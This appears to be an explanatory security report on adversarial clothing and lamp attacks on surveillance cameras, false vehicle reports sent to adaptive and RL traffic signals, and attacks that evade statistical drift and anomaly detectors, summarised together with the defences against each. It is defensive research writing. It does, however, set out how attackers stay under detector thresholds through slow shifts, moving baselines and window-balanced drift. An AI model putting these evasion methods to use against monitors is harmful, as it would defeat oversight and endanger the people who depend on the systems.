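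The Wyze camera switched on its spotlight or infrared lamps in all ten attack trials and in none of the twenty trials with steady or random light. Operators can log these switches at no cost. They would notice a burst of them at midnight, but switches at dusk would not indicate an attack.

Camera makers can also test the exposures before merging them. The defence by Domeke and colleagues compares the brightness of each exposure with recent normal values and leaves out one that deviates too far. In 756 simulated night scenes, it caught the corrupted exposure every time and rejected no clean ones. The median brightness error in the finished picture fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. The unoptimised prototype added 109 milliseconds to each picture, which is too slow for a camera that takes 30 pictures a second.

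The test was easy because only the longest of the three exposures was ever corrupted. The method can drop only one exposure, so an attacker who spoils two might get past it, as might one who stays just under the threshold. Sudden harmless light, such as a passing headlamp, may also make the method reject an exposure and lose some detail. Operators can't install the defence themselves because commercial cameras don't release the separate exposures.

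### Finding a patch by its influence

A printed pattern misleads only the model and leaves the image intact, so the image still contains evidence of the pattern. One way to find it is to look for a small area with an unusually large influence on the model's output. To measure this influence, the software covers part of the image with a grey square, runs the model again, records the new score, and moves the square to the next position.

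Suppose a detector reports a person when the score is above 0.5, and it gives a woman in a patterned shirt 0.2. Covering the pavement beside her with a blank square barely changes the score. Covering the shirt raises it to 0.8, because the pattern no longer suppresses the evidence from her head and legs. With an ordinary shirt, the same square would hide evidence of a person and lower the score, so a large rise after covering part of a person is suspicious. The software has to look for this rise in regions where the detector reported nobody, so it must check many candidates. Testing a 10 by 10 grid of positions takes 100 extra runs of the model.

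False objects are harder to spot by covering part of the image with a square. When the square covers a patch that makes the detector report a van, the detector stops reporting the van, but it also stops reporting a real van in the distance when the square covers that.

Attackers can adapt by spreading the pattern across a garment. Most of the noRecognition patterns are repeating tiles, designed so that the pattern is visible whichever part of the garment is in view. Covering one tile with a grey square leaves the others working. Attackers who know the defence can also search for patterns that still work when it is applied. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that simple attacks of this kind broke most of the image-cleaning defences of the time.

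### Masks with a guarantee

That result led researchers to look for defences whose strength they could prove. The best known is *PatchCleanser* by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), which never has to locate the patch. It starts from a set of masks chosen so that any patch up to a fixed size lies completely under at least one of them, and then proceeds as follows:

1. The model classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, that answer stands.
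2. If some masks give a different answer from the majority, the software keeps each of these in place and adds every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If a minority answer stays the same under every second mask, it becomes the output. Otherwise the majority answer does.

The guarantee holds for any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks when no patch is present. One mask, A, covers the patch and removes all of the attacker's pixels, so the model classifies the image correctly under A, whatever second mask is added. A wrong answer therefore can't be unanimous in the first step. A wrong minority answer can't survive the second step, because adding A as the second mask restores the correct answer. The correct answer wins either as the majority or as a minority answer that stays the same under every second mask. The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker computed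 the patch, so knowing the defence doesn't help the attacker.

On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, *PatchCleanser* classified 83.9% of clean images correctly. For 62.1% of the images, the proof ruled out any successful attack with one square patch covering 2% of the picture. The second figure is a lower bound, so accuracy under a real attack may be higher.

In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, a patch covering two per cent of the image is a square about 32 pixels wide. The guarantee does not hold if the patch is larger or if there is a second one elsewhere. Larger masks hide more of the object, so the model fails the condition for the guarantee more often. A patterned hoodie is close to the worst case because a mask big enough to cover it also covers most of the person, and the head and legs may not be enough for a detection. The guarantee does not cover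 flashing light because it changes the whole image.

Surveillance systems also have to find an unknown number of objects, so engineers must rework the vote among masks. Masking also takes a lot of computing power. With 36 masks, the model runs 36 times per image when all the answers agree. Five disagreeing masks add 180 runs, for a total of 216. An operator could reduce this by masking only suspicious images, but if a pattern hides the only person in an image, the street looks empty to the model and the image may not be flagged.

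### Waiting for N of M frames

Video allows a check that takes much less computation. Under an N-of-M rule, the system accepts a detection only if it appears in at least N of the last M frames. Suppose a camera analyses ten frames a second, and its detector reports a person in 1% of the frames of an empty yard. The table compares accepting any single detection with requiring detections in three of the last five frames, assuming that frames are independent.

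| | Any single frame | 3 of 5 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest acceptance | 0.1 s | 0.3 s |
| False person accepted in a given five frames | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Wearer hidden in 57% of frames, noticed within 2 s | over 99.9% | at least 84% |
| Wearer hidden in 90% of frames, noticed within 10 s | over 99.9% | at least 16% |

The three-out-of-five rule adds 0.2 seconds and removes nearly all the random false detections, but it also helps people who hide, just as waiting for a second detection did with road signs. A shirt that worked in 57% of frames, the best physical result in *Adversarial T-shirt*, would not have hidden its wearer for long under either rule. A shirt that works in 90% of frames is nearly useless against the single-frame rule but has a good chance against the three-out-of-five rule. An operator who mainly fears intruders should therefore keep N low and handle the extra false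 alarms another way.

Setting N below M makes the system more tolerant of gaps. If intermittent blackouts turn every second frame black, a person visible in the remaining frames can still satisfy a three-out-of-five rule, but never one that requires five frames in a row.

The rule's main assumption is that errors are brief and unrelated, and an attack that lasts longer than M frames violates it. If the detector mistakes a poster for a person, it does so in frame after frame, so the poster satisfies the rule after 0.3 seconds and continues to for as long as it hangs there. Requiring 30 of 50 frames would delay acceptance of the poster to three seconds, but it would also delay acceptance of every real intruder, who can run about 15 metres in that time.

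Patterns that hide people from detectors are also becoming more consistent from frame to frame. According to *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing* (2025), most earlier designs were tuned on single frames and a narrow range of viewpoints, so they degrade rapidly once the wearer moves. The clothing in that paper is designed to work over whole sequences. If such designs work on real cameras, they will remove the flicker between detected and undetected frames that now exposes a wearer. A system can still flag a person who vanishes mid-frame without walking behind anything, but only after at least one good detection.

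### A second model or a second sensor

Swearingen's difficulty in finding a universal pattern suggests a simple defence, running two detectors of different designs on the same video and flagging where they disagree. If each missed a wearer in 60% of frames, and the misses were independent, both would miss in only 36%. Real misses overlap more, because patterns often transfer between models and Swearingen's search selects for those that do. Still, adding a second detector only doubles the computation, whereas masking needs 36 runs or more. The second detector helps little if both are versions of the same design. A city that buys all its cameras from one supplier has this problem at every site.

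Adding a second camera helps more against light attacks than against printed clothing. When Domeke and colleagues aimed the lamp 30 degrees away from the iPhone, the change in brightness fell from 60.6 to 14.7 units, so a lamp aimed at one camera should disturb a second camera off to the side much less. A garment printed all round may fool both cameras if they run the same model.

Sensors that don't depend on visible light are harder to fool with printed patterns. A thermal camera detects body heat through a printed shirt, unless the wearer adds material that masks it. Radar and lidar keep working when the camera picture has gone dark, with the same limits as in cars. But a system may keep using a ruined picture as long as the camera delivers frames in the right format and reports no fault. The software that combines the sensors therefore needs a rule for what to do when they disagree. At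 an unlit depot, for instance, it could treat a radar contact with no matching person on camera as an intruder until a guard has looked at the live picture.

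## Traffic signals fed with false vehicles

Some newer traffic signals take reports from the cars themselves, so an attacker can report a car that doesn't exist without having to fool a sensor, as people using patterned clothing or flashing lamps must. According to *On the Cybersecurity of Traffic Signal Control System With Connected Vehicles* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2022), hardware or firmware at the junction prevents conflicting directions from turning green together, whatever data the controller receives. The main risk from false vehicles is therefore delay.

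### From reported positions to green time

The simplest signals follow a fixed timetable. Actuated signals adjust their timing when sensors such as wire loops in the road detect vehicles. Adaptive signals recalculate their timing plan as demand changes (Irfan, Rahman and colleagues, 2022, *Reinforcement Learning based Cyberattack Model for Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*). Many adaptive designs rely on connected vehicles, which broadcast their position and speed by radio, typically ten times a second. A small roadside computer collects these messages.

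I-SIG, a system sponsored by the US Department of Transportation, shows how messages become green time. It discards messages from outside the mapped area of the junction. For every other vehicle, it works out the lane and the number of seconds until the vehicle reaches the stop line, so a car 140 metres away at 14 metres per second has an arrival time of 10 seconds. It enters the vehicles in a table with a column for each of eight movements, such as the northbound left turn, and a row for each second from 0 to 130. It then searches for the order and lengths of green that minimise the total delay,

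$$D=\sum_i (r_i-a_i).$$

Here $a_i$ is the time vehicle $i$ arrives and $r_i$ is the time the light and the queue ahead allow it to leave. Each green light must last between a fixed minimum and maximum time. I-SIG carries out only the first stage of the plan, then reads the table again and makes a new plan.

Even one false car among a hundred real ones can change the signal plan a great deal if the planner has to serve every reported car in the next green. If the last real northbound car crosses after 12 seconds and a false message reports another arriving at 30 seconds, the green lasts 30 seconds. Fifteen drivers on the cross street then wait 18 seconds longer each, a total of 270 seconds. A planner that could leave the late car for the following green would end this one after 12 seconds.

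### One false car in the I-SIG study

I-SIG had reduced total delay by 26.6% in tests at real junctions in Anthem, Arizona, and Palo Alto, California. In *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (2018), Chen, Yin and colleagues then examined how one vehicle sending false data could affect it. Their attacker parked near the junction and sent messages with valid credentials but a false position and speed. For ethical reasons, they used a commercial traffic simulator instead of real cars. They took 873 snapshots of traffic at a typical junction and tried every possible false arrival time and movement on each.

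The most harmful report increased delay in 99.9% of the snapshots, by 68.1% on average. I-SIG normally reduces delay to 73.4% of what it would be without the system, so an attacked junction has 0.734 × 1.681 = 1.234 times the delay it would have without I-SIG. In nearly every snapshot, the most harmful report was of a car arriving very late, as in the example above. Chen and colleagues call this the "last vehicle advantage".

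The weakness arose because the developers limited the planning algorithm to two stages. The algorithm can plan many stages ahead, but it has to finish within the minimum green of about five to seven seconds, and the roadside computers were slow. With two stages, each movement appears in the plan only once, so every reported car has to fit into that one green. In normal traffic, the limit added only 6.5% to the delay compared with planning five stages. With five stages, the planner can leave the late car for a second green, and the average harm in the snapshots fell to 11.5%.

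I-SIG also has to estimate how many cars have no radio, so faster computers alone would not have been enough. When fewer than 95% of cars are connected, it treats the farthest stationary connected car as the end of the queue and assumes there is one vehicle for every 6.56 metres in front of that car. A false report of a car stopped 200 metres back in an empty lane therefore adds about 30 nonexistent cars to the table.

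Chen and colleagues then simulated a real junction for an hour at a time, using traffic volumes they had counted from video. The attacker could send a new false report before every plan. The table gives the increase in total delay.

| Share of cars connected | Two planning stages | Five planning stages |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.7% (late car) | 4.8% (extra or extended green) |
| 75% | 61.7% (late car) | 181.6% (phantom queue) |
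| 50% | 64.2% (late car) | 193.3% (phantom queue) |
| 25% | 46.2% (late car) | 133.2% (phantom queue) |

The setting that fixed the first weakness made the junction far more vulnerable whenever some cars had no radio. A five-stage planner may postpone real cars in favour of phantom ones, and the next false report can delay them again. Left-turning cars overflowed their short lanes and blocked through traffic. On one approach, 22% of the drivers who arrived during the jam needed more than seven minutes for a trip that normally took half a minute. The increase estimated from the snapshots was only about 34% because they measured a single round of this attack.

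A later test by Feng and colleagues, including four of the original researchers, produced smaller delays. It combined simulated traffic with real radios at Mcity, a closed test site at the University of Michigan. The attacker could add one false car per signal cycle, in one direction, and had to make its path resemble ordinary driving. A late car raised average delay by 23.0% when every car was connected and by 17.6% when half were. A phantom queue raised it by 8.7%. With every car connected, the attacker found a believable path in only 22 of 42 cycles. The junctions and settings also differed from those in the earlier study, so the need for a believable path may not explain the whole difference. Still, the 2018 figures come from a system that checked little more than whether a car was on the map.

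### Controllers trained by reinforcement learning

I-SIG follows a planning procedure that engineers wrote. Newer designs use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a program tries different timings in simulation and receives a reward when fewer cars wait. The resulting controller has no explicit rule like "serve every reported car", so engineers cannot find its weaknesses by reading a written procedure.

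Li, Zhu and Feng (2025), in *Learning Adversarial Attacks on Adaptive Traffic Signal Control Systems Under Cooperative Perception*, a work-in-progress paper from the VehicleSec symposium, attacked an adaptive signal controller based on reinforcement learning (RL). Under cooperative perception, connected cars report both themselves and the vehicles their sensors detect, so one false car can report a whole group of others. The attacker was also an RL program. According to the team's poster, it chose an approach to the intersection and the number of false vehicles for each stretch of road, and its reward was the total delay minus a penalty for the vehicles it added. It raised average delay by 62.5%. It had no access to the controller's parameters, but it received the same traffic data as the controller, which is more than a driver at the roadside can usually see.

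Stern and Kiani (2026) compared RL signal controllers under attack with a fixed timetable calculated by a standard method. Their report, *Cybersecurity of next-generation traffic signal control with CAVs*, was written for a federally funded research centre at the University of Michigan. They simulated four junctions in Hennepin County, Minnesota, using the county's traffic data. Each junction had its own RL controller, which received counts of arriving and departing vehicles. The attack added a random number of vehicles to the counts for one randomly chosen phase. The average number added ranged from about one to five, depending on the attack's severity, and they ran each severity level ten times.

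Without an attack, the RL controllers left fewer cars stopped than the timetable did, both off-peak and at peak times. They performed worse as the false counts grew, while the timetable, which uses no live data, was unaffected. At peak times, demand was so high that every controller was unstable even without an attack, so the off-peak comparison is clearer. The report plots the number of stopped cars but gives no percentages to compare with the 62.5%. Its false counts were random, and an attacker who chose them deliberately could probably do more damage.

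Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026), in *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, simulated a junction in Cologne with a reinforcement-learning controller and an attacker who could only exaggerate the queues on one approach, by up to 20 cars per lane. The average wait was about 5 seconds without an attack and about 10 with random exaggeration. An attacker who trained a copy of the controller by watching the lights raised it to 15 or 16 seconds. Simply reporting the largest allowed queue every time raised it to about 17, the same as an attack computed with full knowledge of the controller's parameters. The wait rose much further, to about 56 seconds, only when the attacker could alter every reading in any direction.

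Keeping the model secret would therefore have done little to protect this junction, and an attacker would not have needed AI. Training a copy of the model did let the attacker choose among goals, such as a shorter wait on their own approach at other drivers' expense. Anyone defending such a signal should start with the reports it accepts.

### Sudden bursts and slow poisoning

A queue that grows from 6 cars to 26 in one second is easy to flag, because 20 cars can't arrive that fast. In *An Innovative Attack Modelling and Attack Detection Approach*, Dasgupta, Hollis and colleagues (2021) designed a false data injection attack that avoids such jumps. They called it "slow poisoning", though it isn't data poisoning.

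The controller gives the green to the movement with the longest average wait, $W/n$, where $W$ is the total time its vehicles have waited and $n$ is the number of vehicles. A false car that keeps moving raises $n$ but adds nothing to $W$. If six eastbound cars have waited 40 seconds each, four moving false cars lower the average from 40 to 24 seconds, and a cross street with an average of 30 gets the green instead. False cars therefore take green time away from their own approach under this rule, while in I-SIG they attract it. To trace a growing queue back to false reports, staff need to know which rule their signal follows.

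The attacker adds false cars at the far end of the approach, only where there is a gap, and keeps them at normal following distances. At one every 20 seconds, the attacker would have added 30 after ten minutes, but never more than one at a time.

Dasgupta and colleagues first tried to detect the attack with a neural network that predicted the number of cars on the approach each second from recent counts and waiting times. It raised an alarm if the prediction was wrong by more than three cars, the largest error in attack-free data, rounded up. The attack began at 400 seconds, but the error didn't cross the threshold until around 1,750 seconds, more than 22 minutes later. The network's input included the false cars, so its predictions rose with them.

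The researchers then gave the network the counts and waiting times for traffic heading towards the approach from the next junction upstream. The false cars first appeared after that junction, so its data remained correct. When the approach filled up without matching traffic upstream, the prediction error exceeded the threshold, and the detector flagged those periods. This check is sensible, but the evidence for it is thin because it comes from a single simulated layout with light traffic, and the paper gives no false alarm rate. Real cars that pull out of a car park between the two junctions could cause false alarms, and an attacker who also forged the upstream reports could make the counts match again. Change detectors that add up small deviations over time are another way to catch a slow rise.

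The 2021 simulation may also have exaggerated the queues, because some real cars may have been stuck behind false ones. Irfan and colleagues, who trained a reinforcement learning program to choose when and where to add false cars, point out that radio messages take up no road space. They describe their own simulation as the first to remove the false cars so that they cannot obstruct real ones.

### Signed messages and believable paths

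Under the US scheme for connected vehicles, each car signs its messages with a digital certificate, and the roadside computer can reject messages without a valid signature. This stops an attacker who has a transmitter but no certificate. It also makes it harder for one attacker to pose as many vehicles, known as a Sybil attack, because each false identity needs its own certificate.

A signature proves who sent a message but not that the message is true. In the I-SIG study, every false message carried a valid signature because the attacker had tampered with equipment inside a legitimate car. Cooperative perception weakens the protection further because one certificate can cover a report of many detected vehicles.

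The roadside computer therefore also needs to check whether the reported movement is plausible. Feng and colleagues propose three levels of checks. The first tests whether each value is possible, which rules out a speed of 400 km/h. The second tests whether successive messages are physically consistent, since a car travelling at 10 metres per second cannot move 50 metres in the next second. The third compares the car's whole path with those of other cars. To arrive late enough to extend the green, a false car has to slow down with a clear road ahead, which real drivers seldom do.

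At Mcity, the attacker designed the false paths to pass the first two levels, so the results depend on the third.

| Attack | Cars connected | Added delay without checks | False paths sent | False paths identified | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late car | 100% | 23.0% | 22 | 21 | 1.1% |
| Late car | 50% | 17.6% | 32 | 30 | 4.9% |
| Phantom queue | 50% | 8.7% | 30 | 21 | 3.7% |

Feng and colleagues report detection rates of 100%, 100% and 95.2% for the three rows, which are higher than the rates calculated from the counts. They left one false path out of the first rate because there were too few normal cars to compare it with, and similar omissions probably explain the difference in the other rows. The check found only 70% of the phantom queues when all the false paths sent are counted. It is likely to be weakest late at night, when few cars are about, although a miss would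 then affect fewer drivers.

The check also misses a false car that drives through at normal speed, but such a car has little effect on the lights, so an attacker who wants to avoid detection has to accept causing less delay. A stricter threshold would raise the false alarm rate, and the signal doesn't plan properly for real drivers it wrongly rejects. *Hardening the CAV Ecosystem to Reduce Cybersecurity Risks* (Zhang, Mao and Feng, 2026) compares predicted and observed paths in real traffic data and reports high accuracy, though for attacks on vehicles rather than signals.

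### Counting the cars a second way

Chen and colleagues doubted that any check based only on the attacker's own messages would work. They suggested using the wire loops that many cities have buried at the stop line. If a signal turns green for 15 phantom cars and nothing crosses the loop in the first few seconds, the controller can end the green early, as actuated signals already do when traffic runs out. The other drivers then lose several seconds instead of 30.

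Loops are less useful against a single fake late-arriving car, because a car that is supposedly still 300 metres away would not have crossed the loop yet. A camera can see farther up the road, but printed patterns and flashing lamps can fool it.

Loops are also harder to attack than radio receivers because they send their data by wire. But Feng and colleagues cite an earlier study in which false data from a single detector congested a whole corridor. The simulated attack in Hennepin County altered detector counts directly. If the loop counts and the radio messages reach the controller through the same compromised equipment, an attacker can change both.

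Neighbouring junctions can provide a further count. In *Research probes cyber risks in next-generation traffic signals*, an article from CCAT, which funded the Hennepin County work, Stern recommends "federation", in which junctions share their counts so that inconsistencies can be detected. The abstract of the Stern and Kiani report presents federation as a way to overcome the vulnerability, but according to the article, the simulation did not include it. The report tested a related change to training, which rewarded each controller for results at its own and adjacent junctions instead of across the whole network. This reduced the number of stopped cars, but it does not show that shared counts can expose an attack.

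### Limits on each report, and the fixed timetable

Engineers can also limit how much any report can change the signal timing. The maximum green already does this, and was 30 seconds in the Mcity test. A lower maximum would reduce the harm from false cars but would also end some greens before long queues of real cars had cleared. A narrower rule could limit the number of cars without radios that the system infers from one message. With a limit of five, the false car standing 200 metres back would add five phantom cars instead of 30. But the system could then undercount real queues, especially when few cars are connected, because one message may be the only evidence of a queue of 20.

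None of these studies tested such a limit. It would do little against slow poisoning, in which each report looks normal and only many reports together cause harm.

The most drastic remedy is to ignore vehicle reports and return to a fixed timetable. This protects signals only against false traffic data, although Stern calls fixed-time signals "bulletproof when it comes to cybersecurity". Feng and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers entered a signal network by radio and could change the timings directly. They also cite a simulation of downtown Austin, Texas, in which disabling a few signals raised total delay by more than 400%. Controller software may also be vulnerable, and *A Systematic Security Analysis of Traffic Signal Controllers* (2026) traces how accepted inputs pass through it to the lights.

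A permanent return to the timetable would also give up the benefit of adaptive control. If the timetable performs as well as the control that I-SIG replaced, and its delay is set at 100, then I-SIG's delay is 73 in normal operation, 123 under the late-car attack and 215 under the worst phantom-queue attack. Adaptive control therefore gives less delay overall unless late-car attacks take up more than about 53% of the time, or the worst phantom-queue attacks more than about 19%. The lost benefit may be larger with newer designs. USDOT's *An Advanced Traffic Control Model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) reports reductions of up to 35% in vehicle and pedestrian delay, from simulation and from tests at Mcity.

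These break-even points are rough because all the delays under attack were measured in simulated traffic. Feng and colleagues used real radios but virtual cars, and in 2022 they knew of no real attack on a signal system that relied on connected vehicles. The RL controllers have even less of a track record, since Stern still describes their use on real signals as a matter of time.

Switching to the timetable only when the checks fail would preserve most of the benefit. An attacker could then send obviously false reports to force the switch, but would cause no more than the ordinary delay of a fixed timetable. The switch does not clear a queue that has built up while staff decide what to do. At peak times in Hennepin County, the timetable could not keep up with demand even without an attack.

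Some highway equipment has no equally harmless fallback. *Smart Highways Need Stronger Protection* (gHale, 2026) describes a project that Georgia's Department of Transportation and Georgia Tech began in December 2025 on the industrial controllers that raise and lower the gates of reversible lanes, where traffic runs in opposite directions at different times of day. Before the lanes change direction, the system has to confirm that they are empty, so hiding one real car there could be more dangerous than reporting thirty false ones at a junction. The researchers study the controllers in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the state's network, and are evaluating machine learning to flag irregular data. The work is still a proof of concept.

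## Alarms for sudden change in sensor data, and the changes they miss

The detector in the slow-poisoning simulation missed the false cars for more than 22 minutes. It checked each second's error separately, so an error just under the threshold raised no alarm. A cumulative-sum detector adds such errors together. Factories have long used this method to monitor quality, and iTeh Standards' *Control charts* summarises an international standard for it.

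Suppose a plant has a flow meter on the pipe that fills a water tank, and the meter sends one reading a minute. The readings average 100 litres per minute, with a standard deviation (the typical size of the random variation) of 5 litres per minute. An attacker on the plant's network can change the readings before they reach the control room.

### Adding up small deviations

The detector keeps a running sum, which it updates with every reading:

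$$S(t)=\max\big(0,\; S(t-1)+z(t)-k\big)$$

Here $z(t)$ is how many standard deviations the reading is above normal, so a reading of 110 litres gives $z=2$. Subtracting a small allowance $k$ from every reading lets $S$ fall back to zero when there is only ordinary noise. The alarm sounds when $S$ reaches the threshold $h$. This sum detects only rises, so engineers usually run a second one, with the sign of $z$ reversed, to detect falls.

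Common settings are $k=0.5$ and $h=5$. On average, a jump of 3 standard deviations, to 115 litres, adds 2.5 to the sum per reading and reaches the threshold in 2 readings. A jump of 1 standard deviation, to 105 litres, adds 0.5 per reading and takes about 10. A sustained shift of 0.4 standard deviations, to 102 litres, subtracts 0.1 per reading on average, so the sum doesn't grow steadily.

Random noise changes these times somewhat. The table gives the averages that JMP, a statistics software company, publishes for a pair of sums with these settings. The last column is for a simpler alarm that sounds when a single reading is more than 3 standard deviations from normal.

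| Shift, in standard deviations | Flow reported (litres per minute) | Readings to alarm, cumulative sum | Readings to alarm, single-reading limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25 | 101.25 | 139 | 281 |
| 0.5 | 102.5 | 38 | 155 |
| 1 | 105 | 10.4 | 44 |
| 3 | 115 | 2.57 | 2 |

At one reading a minute, these figures are also minutes. A jump to 105 litres raises an alarm after about ten minutes instead of 44, while either method detects a jump to 115 in two or three minutes. The top row is the false alarm interval, for which the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives 465 readings, or seven and three-quarter hours here. A one-sided sum, which detects only rises, gives a false alarm about half as often, roughly every 930 readings, according to the formula linking two-sided and one-sided intervals in JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length*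 (2026).

One false alarm per shift may be tolerable for one meter. A plant with 200 such meters would have about 620 a day. Engineers can reduce this by raising $h$, and a standard approximation by the statistician David Siegmund shows how much delay that costs. For a single sum and a shift of $\mu$ standard deviations, the average number of readings before an alarm is

$$N \approx \frac{e^{-2db}+2db-1}{2d^2}, \qquad d=\mu-k,\quad b=h+1.166.$$

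With no shift, $d$ is negative and the exponential term makes $N$ grow very quickly as $h$ rises. With a shift of 1, $d$ is positive and $N$ grows only in proportion to $h$. Raising $h$ from 5 to 8 increases the time to detect a jump to 105 litres from 10 minutes to 16, but cuts the 200 meters' false alarms from about 620 a day to about 30. These calculations assume the noise in one reading is independent of the noise in the next. Flow readings taken a second apart tend to be similar, so a plant that samples faster should measure its own false alarm rate.

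By the same approximation, a shift of 0.4 still raises an alarm after about 60 readings on average, or about 170 with $h=8$, because noise occasionally pushes the sum over the threshold. Staff would have little reason to suspect an attack from one such alarm, but alarms every hour instead of every eight hours should make them check the meter. An attacker who replaces the readings altogether can also leave out the noise. If the meter reports exactly 102 every minute, the sum never rises above zero. But a real flow meter's readings always vary, so a simple check on their spread would expose this.

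A reading that overstates the flow by two litres per minute adds up to 2,880 litres a day that never entered the tank. Such a small shift may be harmless if the plant only displays the reading, but serious if a controller uses the total flow to decide how much chemical to add.

### When the baseline moves with the attacker

The arithmetic so far assumes that "normal" stays at 100 litres. Real plants change with the seasons and wear, so engineers often recalculate the normal value from recent readings. Suppose the detector uses the average of the previous 100 readings. If an attacker raises the reading by 0.025 litres each minute, it stays only about a quarter of a standard deviation above this moving average, so the sum does not build up. After a day the meter reports 136 litres, and the only sign of the attack is that the detector has raised about ten chance alarms instead of three. With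 the normal value fixed at 100 litres, the sum would have crossed the threshold in under two and a half hours, even without noise.

*Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) describes this danger for industrial control systems. An attacker who controls some of the sensors shifts the readings slowly, in a direction that sets off neither the intrusion detector nor the drift detector.

One remedy is to keep the original baseline as well as the moving one. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (Michel, Khan and colleagues, 2026) does this when choosing which measurements of network traffic an attack detector should use. Its stability score combines the change from one period to the next with the total change since the start, so a measurement that drifts slowly and steadily is not mistaken for a stable one. In one test scenario, detectors using the chosen measurements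 scored 0.60 for retained performance at the end, compared with 0.38 for those using standard traffic measurements. The score was designed for choosing measurements in advance, and it does not distinguish drift caused by an attacker from drift with a legitimate cause. For example, a water plant's readings would also move further from their original baseline if the town were growing.

### Comparing old readings with new ones

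A cumulative sum needs a normal value and a standard deviation. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs neither. It keeps a window of past readings, tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part, and compares their averages. If $n_0$ old and $n_1$ new readings have averages $\bar x_0$ and $\bar x_1$, the alarm sounds when

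$$|\bar x_0-\bar x_1| \ge \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}}, \qquad \frac1m=\frac1{n_0}+\frac1{n_1},\quad n=n_0+n_1.$$

The readings must lie between 0 and 1, and $\delta$ limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. After an alarm, ADWIN shrinks the window by discarding the oldest readings, and the window grows again while the stream is stable.

If the meter's scale runs from 0 to 200 litres and $\delta$ is 0.01, the averages of 1,000 old readings and 100 new ones have to differ by about 53 litres. With 1,000 new readings, 23 litres is enough. A tighter version of the formula, which uses the actual spread of the readings, lowers this to about 5 litres, or one standard deviation. The cumulative sum detects a jump of that size in ten minutes, while ADWIN needs up to 1,000 minutes. ADWIN is slower because it assumes much less about the readings, which makes it suitable for a stream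 whose normal level nobody knows in advance.

ADWIN's automatic reset creates a security risk. Once ADWIN sounds the alarm and drops the old readings, it treats the new level as normal. If nobody investigates that alarm, an attacker can hold the meter at 115 litres without triggering another.

### Counting a model's mistakes

ADWIN can monitor a model's errors instead of its inputs, and the drift detection method (DDM) monitors only errors. Suppose a model labels each minute of pump data "normal" or "faulty", and someone later checks each label. After $i$ labelled minutes, DDM calculates the error rate $p_i$ and its standard deviation $s_i=\sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$, and stores their values from when their sum was lowest as $p_{\min}$ and $s_{\min}$. It gives a warning when $p_i+s_i$ exceeds $p_{\min}+2s_{\min}$ and declares drift at $p_{\min}+3s_{\min}$.

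If the model was wrong in 50 of its first 1,000 minutes, its error rate is 5%, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. DDM then issues a warning when the error rate reaches 6.4% and a drift alarm when it reaches 7.1%. If the pump changes and the model is suddenly wrong 30% of the time, the warning comes after about 28 more labelled minutes and the alarm after about 56. Between the warning and the alarm, the system typically stores the incoming data, which it uses to train a replacement model.

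The early drift detection method (EDDM) measures the distance between errors. According to scikit-multiflow's *skmultiflow.drift_detection.EDDM*, it is meant to find gradual drift sooner while still handling abrupt drift well. As described by Menelaus, another software library, the test adds two standard deviations to the average distance between errors, then divides this sum by the largest value it has reached. If errors used to come about every 20 minutes, with a standard deviation of 20, the largest value is 60. If they now come every 17 minutes, with a standard deviation of 17, the sum is 51 and the ratio is 0.85, which would trigger an alarm set to go off below 0.9.

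Both methods can find drift that the inputs don't show, such as when a worn bearing starts to fail at a vibration level that used to be harmless. But they need true labels promptly. If an engineer inspects the pump only once a week, DDM would take a week or more instead of 56 minutes. Kuppa and Le-Khac estimate that labelling 0.01% of a stream of over a million web samples a day would take analysts eight hours. An attacker who forges the data used to determine the labels can also hide the errors. Michel and colleagues add that alarms based on a model's performance are no more reliable than the model itself.

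### Streams that drift without an alarm

Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*, worked out which changes escape detectors that compare two windows of data. For example, a detector might compare a meter's latest 100 one-minute readings with the 100 before them. An attacker makes the meter repeatedly report about 110 litres for 50 minutes, then about 90 for the next 50. Every window of 100 readings then contains 50 high and 50 low readings, so the two windows always look alike.

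To construct such streams in general, the researchers mix two distributions of readings, $P$ and $Q$. At time $t$, a reading comes from $P$ with probability $f(t)$ and otherwise from $Q$. The detector misses the drift if $f$ has the same average in both windows, for every pair of windows it compares:

$$\frac{1}{|W_1|}\int_{W_1} f(t)\,dt=\frac{1}{|W_2|}\int_{W_2} f(t)\,dt.$$

In the example, $f$ switches between 1 and 0 every 50 minutes and averages one half in every window. Hinder and colleagues prove that whenever drift goes undetected, the probability of any given set of readings likewise has the same average in both windows, provided that sampling is so frequent that chance errors vanish and the detector's measure of difference is sound. This condition depends only on the choice of windows, so a better statistical test doesn't help.

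They tested the theory on artificial streams of 1,000 samples, with 500 runs for each combination of stream and detector. In each run, they recorded the smallest p-value the detector calculated. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing has changed. Detectors usually sound an alarm only when it is below 0.05 or a stricter limit.

| What the detector compares new readings with | Drift that escapes | Smallest p-value, exceeded in 90% of runs |
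|---|---|---|
| The window just before, of equal length | Any pattern that repeats once per window length | 0.27 |
| A fixed initial period | The same, if its average matches the initial period | 0.28 |
| Everything since the start | Any change within the initial period, then a constant mix with the same average | 0.27 |

A detector with a limit of 0.05 would have missed these streams in at least nine runs out of ten. The results matched the theory in all but one of the combinations tested.

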